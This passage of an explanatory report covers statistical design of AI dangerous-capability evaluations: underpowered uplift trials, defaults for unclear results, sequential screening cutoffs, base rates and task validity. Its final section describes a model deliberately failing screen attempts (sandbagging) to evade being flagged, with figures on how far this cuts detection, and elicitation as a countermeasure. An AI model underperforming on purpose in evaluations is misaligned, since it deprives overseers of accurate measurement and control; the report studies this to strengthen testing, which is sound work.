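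Of the participants with AI help, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) of those without it. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. A developer who presumes that a model is safe would not flag it based on this result, but one who presumes that a model doubles the success rate until the data rule that out could not clear it either.

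The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial with about 75 people per group would detect that difference 90% of the time. At the success rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% with the usual 80% power, a trial needs about 430 people per group. The confirming study in this example, with 4% misses and 5% false alarms, needs about 630 per group to detect the same rise.

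If a rule has no default, the developer has to decide what an unclear result means, usually with a release date approaching. Bova and colleagues list this as a way testing can fail, with developers dismissing early warnings as false alarms and putting their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. If the developer in the example ran a trial with 36% power and treated every unclear result as a clearance, the procedure would miss 64% of dangerous models instead of 5%.

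Treating an unclear result as dangerous keeps the 5% limit, but it holds back many safe models. With 75 people per group and a 5% success rate without AI, a trial of a harmless model would convincingly rule out a doubling of that rate only about a quarter of the time. This gives the developer a strong incentive to pay for a larger trial, as it should. A third option is to keep safeguards in place while collecting more data, and to name the date and sample size at which the default takes over. Ling and colleagues note that sequential evaluations can end in abstention, but the rule still has to state what happens after one.

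If 5% of people succeed without help, Hong's 4 successes in 77 are about three times as probable if AI has no effect as if it doubles the rate. Under a rule with 4% misses and 5% false alarms, clearing a model requires this likelihood ratio to reach about 24. The developer could run a second trial and multiply its ratio by the first instead of starting again, provided it sets the calculation beforehand.

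A graded measure of progress would also help. Participants with AI help were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and in an exploratory model, the probability that AI helped people get further on each task was 81% to 96%. These analyses are suggestive, but a developer can count a graded measure toward the error limits only if it names that measure as the main outcome in advance. A pilot study would give a better estimate of how many people succeed without help, which Hong and colleagues got wrong when planning their study.

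### The rule in full

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers a template for developers behind the leading edge that also starts with low-cost evaluations and moves to hazardous-capability thresholds later. A rule with stated error rates needs more detail. For a developer that tests every two months, it could read as follows:

1. The developer publishes the type of task, the acceptable rate of 20%, the capability threshold of 40%, and the rate of 31% that the screen must catch after subtracting the buffer.
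2. Every two months and before each release, the model attempts randomly chosen tasks. Each success adds 0.438 to a running total and each failure subtracts 0.148.
3. At −4.50 the developer clears the model. At 2.29, or after 300 attempts without a decision, the developer escalates it.
4. Between full screens, the developer tracks small batches on a cumulative-sum chart, and a flag on the chart leads to a full screen.
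5. Escalation starts a confirming study with at most 4% misses. Stricter safeguards begin at once, as they did when OpenAI escalated Astra.
6. An unclear result counts as dangerous until a further study, of a size stated in advance, says otherwise.
7. The developer may change a cutoff only between screens, and gives the confirming study to a random sample of cleared models.

The boundaries are the same as in the version without a buffer, because they depend only on the error limits. The steps are smaller, because a success is weaker evidence for 31% over 20% than for 40% over 20%, so the cap rises from 100 attempts to 300. The false alarm limit applies to each screen, so a safe model still faces the 47% yearly risk of a false alarm shown in the table above.

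### There is no true base rate for a new model

Without a measured base rate, the developer can't calculate how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous. But the error rates don't depend on the base rate, so a flag always multiplies the odds of danger by at least 9.9, and a clearance always divides them by at least 90.

The developer also needs only a rough range for the probability that a model is dangerous before screening. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a miss is as bad as running 100 confirming studies and a false alarm is as bad as running 10. Escalating only flagged models then minimizes expected loss if that probability is anywhere between about 0.2% and 59%. Below that range, even a flagged model isn't worth a confirming study, and above it, even a cleared model is worth one.

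If a miss is as bad as having to run 1,000 confirming studies, the range of probabilities of danger at which a screen is worth running falls to between 0.02% and 12%. A developer who thinks a new model is more than 12% likely to be dangerous should then skip the screen and start the confirming study right away. The most capable models could easily be above 12%, so a screen is most useful for models that are probably safe.

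### The tasks may not track the danger

A model could be dangerous without being good at the practice tasks. Suppose 10% of dangerous models do no better on them than a safe model. The screen will clear about 90% of these, and the procedure's total miss rate will rise from 5% to about 14%, even though every boundary is set correctly.

Gekker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which a model has to exploit a flaw in some code. Contamination is one difficulty, as it was with Astra's perfect benchmark score. A model with internet access may also find a description of the flaw. Blocking the internet prevents this, but real attackers have access to it, so the two versions of the task measure slightly different abilities.

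Hong's trial shows that the error can also be in the opposite direction. AI models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but the trial found no clear benefit for beginners in the laboratory. Participants often couldn't get accurate answers about molecular cloning, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, since people with better tools or more practice might have gained more.

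Screening with several kinds of task and escalating a model that fails any one screen catches more kinds of danger but also adds false alarms. With three independent screens, a 10% false-alarm rate on each becomes 27% overall, and keeping the overall rate at 10% means allowing each screen about 3.5%. An accurate statement of the rule is that it misses at most 5% of models that succeed at least 31% of the time on these tasks. Only follow-up of cleared models can begin to show how many dangerous models the rule misses.

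### Models may underperform on the screen

If a model can succeed 40% of the time but deliberately fails a quarter of the attempts it would have won, its observed rate is 30%, and its chance of being flagged by the screen without a buffer falls from 99% to about 70%. If it deliberately fails half of them, its observed rate is 20%, the same as an acceptable model's, and the screen flags it at most 10% of the time. More attempts don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the lowered rate.

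Before the test, evaluators have to draw out the model's full ability through fine-tuning, better prompts, tools or more computing time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends this process, called *elicitation*, with effort comparable to a determined attacker's. In one case the paper cites, tools and step-by-step reasoning improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. Elicitation also reduces the chance that a capable model deliberately fails the test.

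The paper doesn't settle how much elicitation is enough, since further improvement is always possible. Developers could at least report how much effort they put into elicitation and how much it raised the success rate. If the rate was still rising when they stopped, they should add the expected further gain to the buffer. If there is evidence that a model is holding back, they should escalate it whatever its score, and the confirming study should use methods that don't depend on the model's cooperation.
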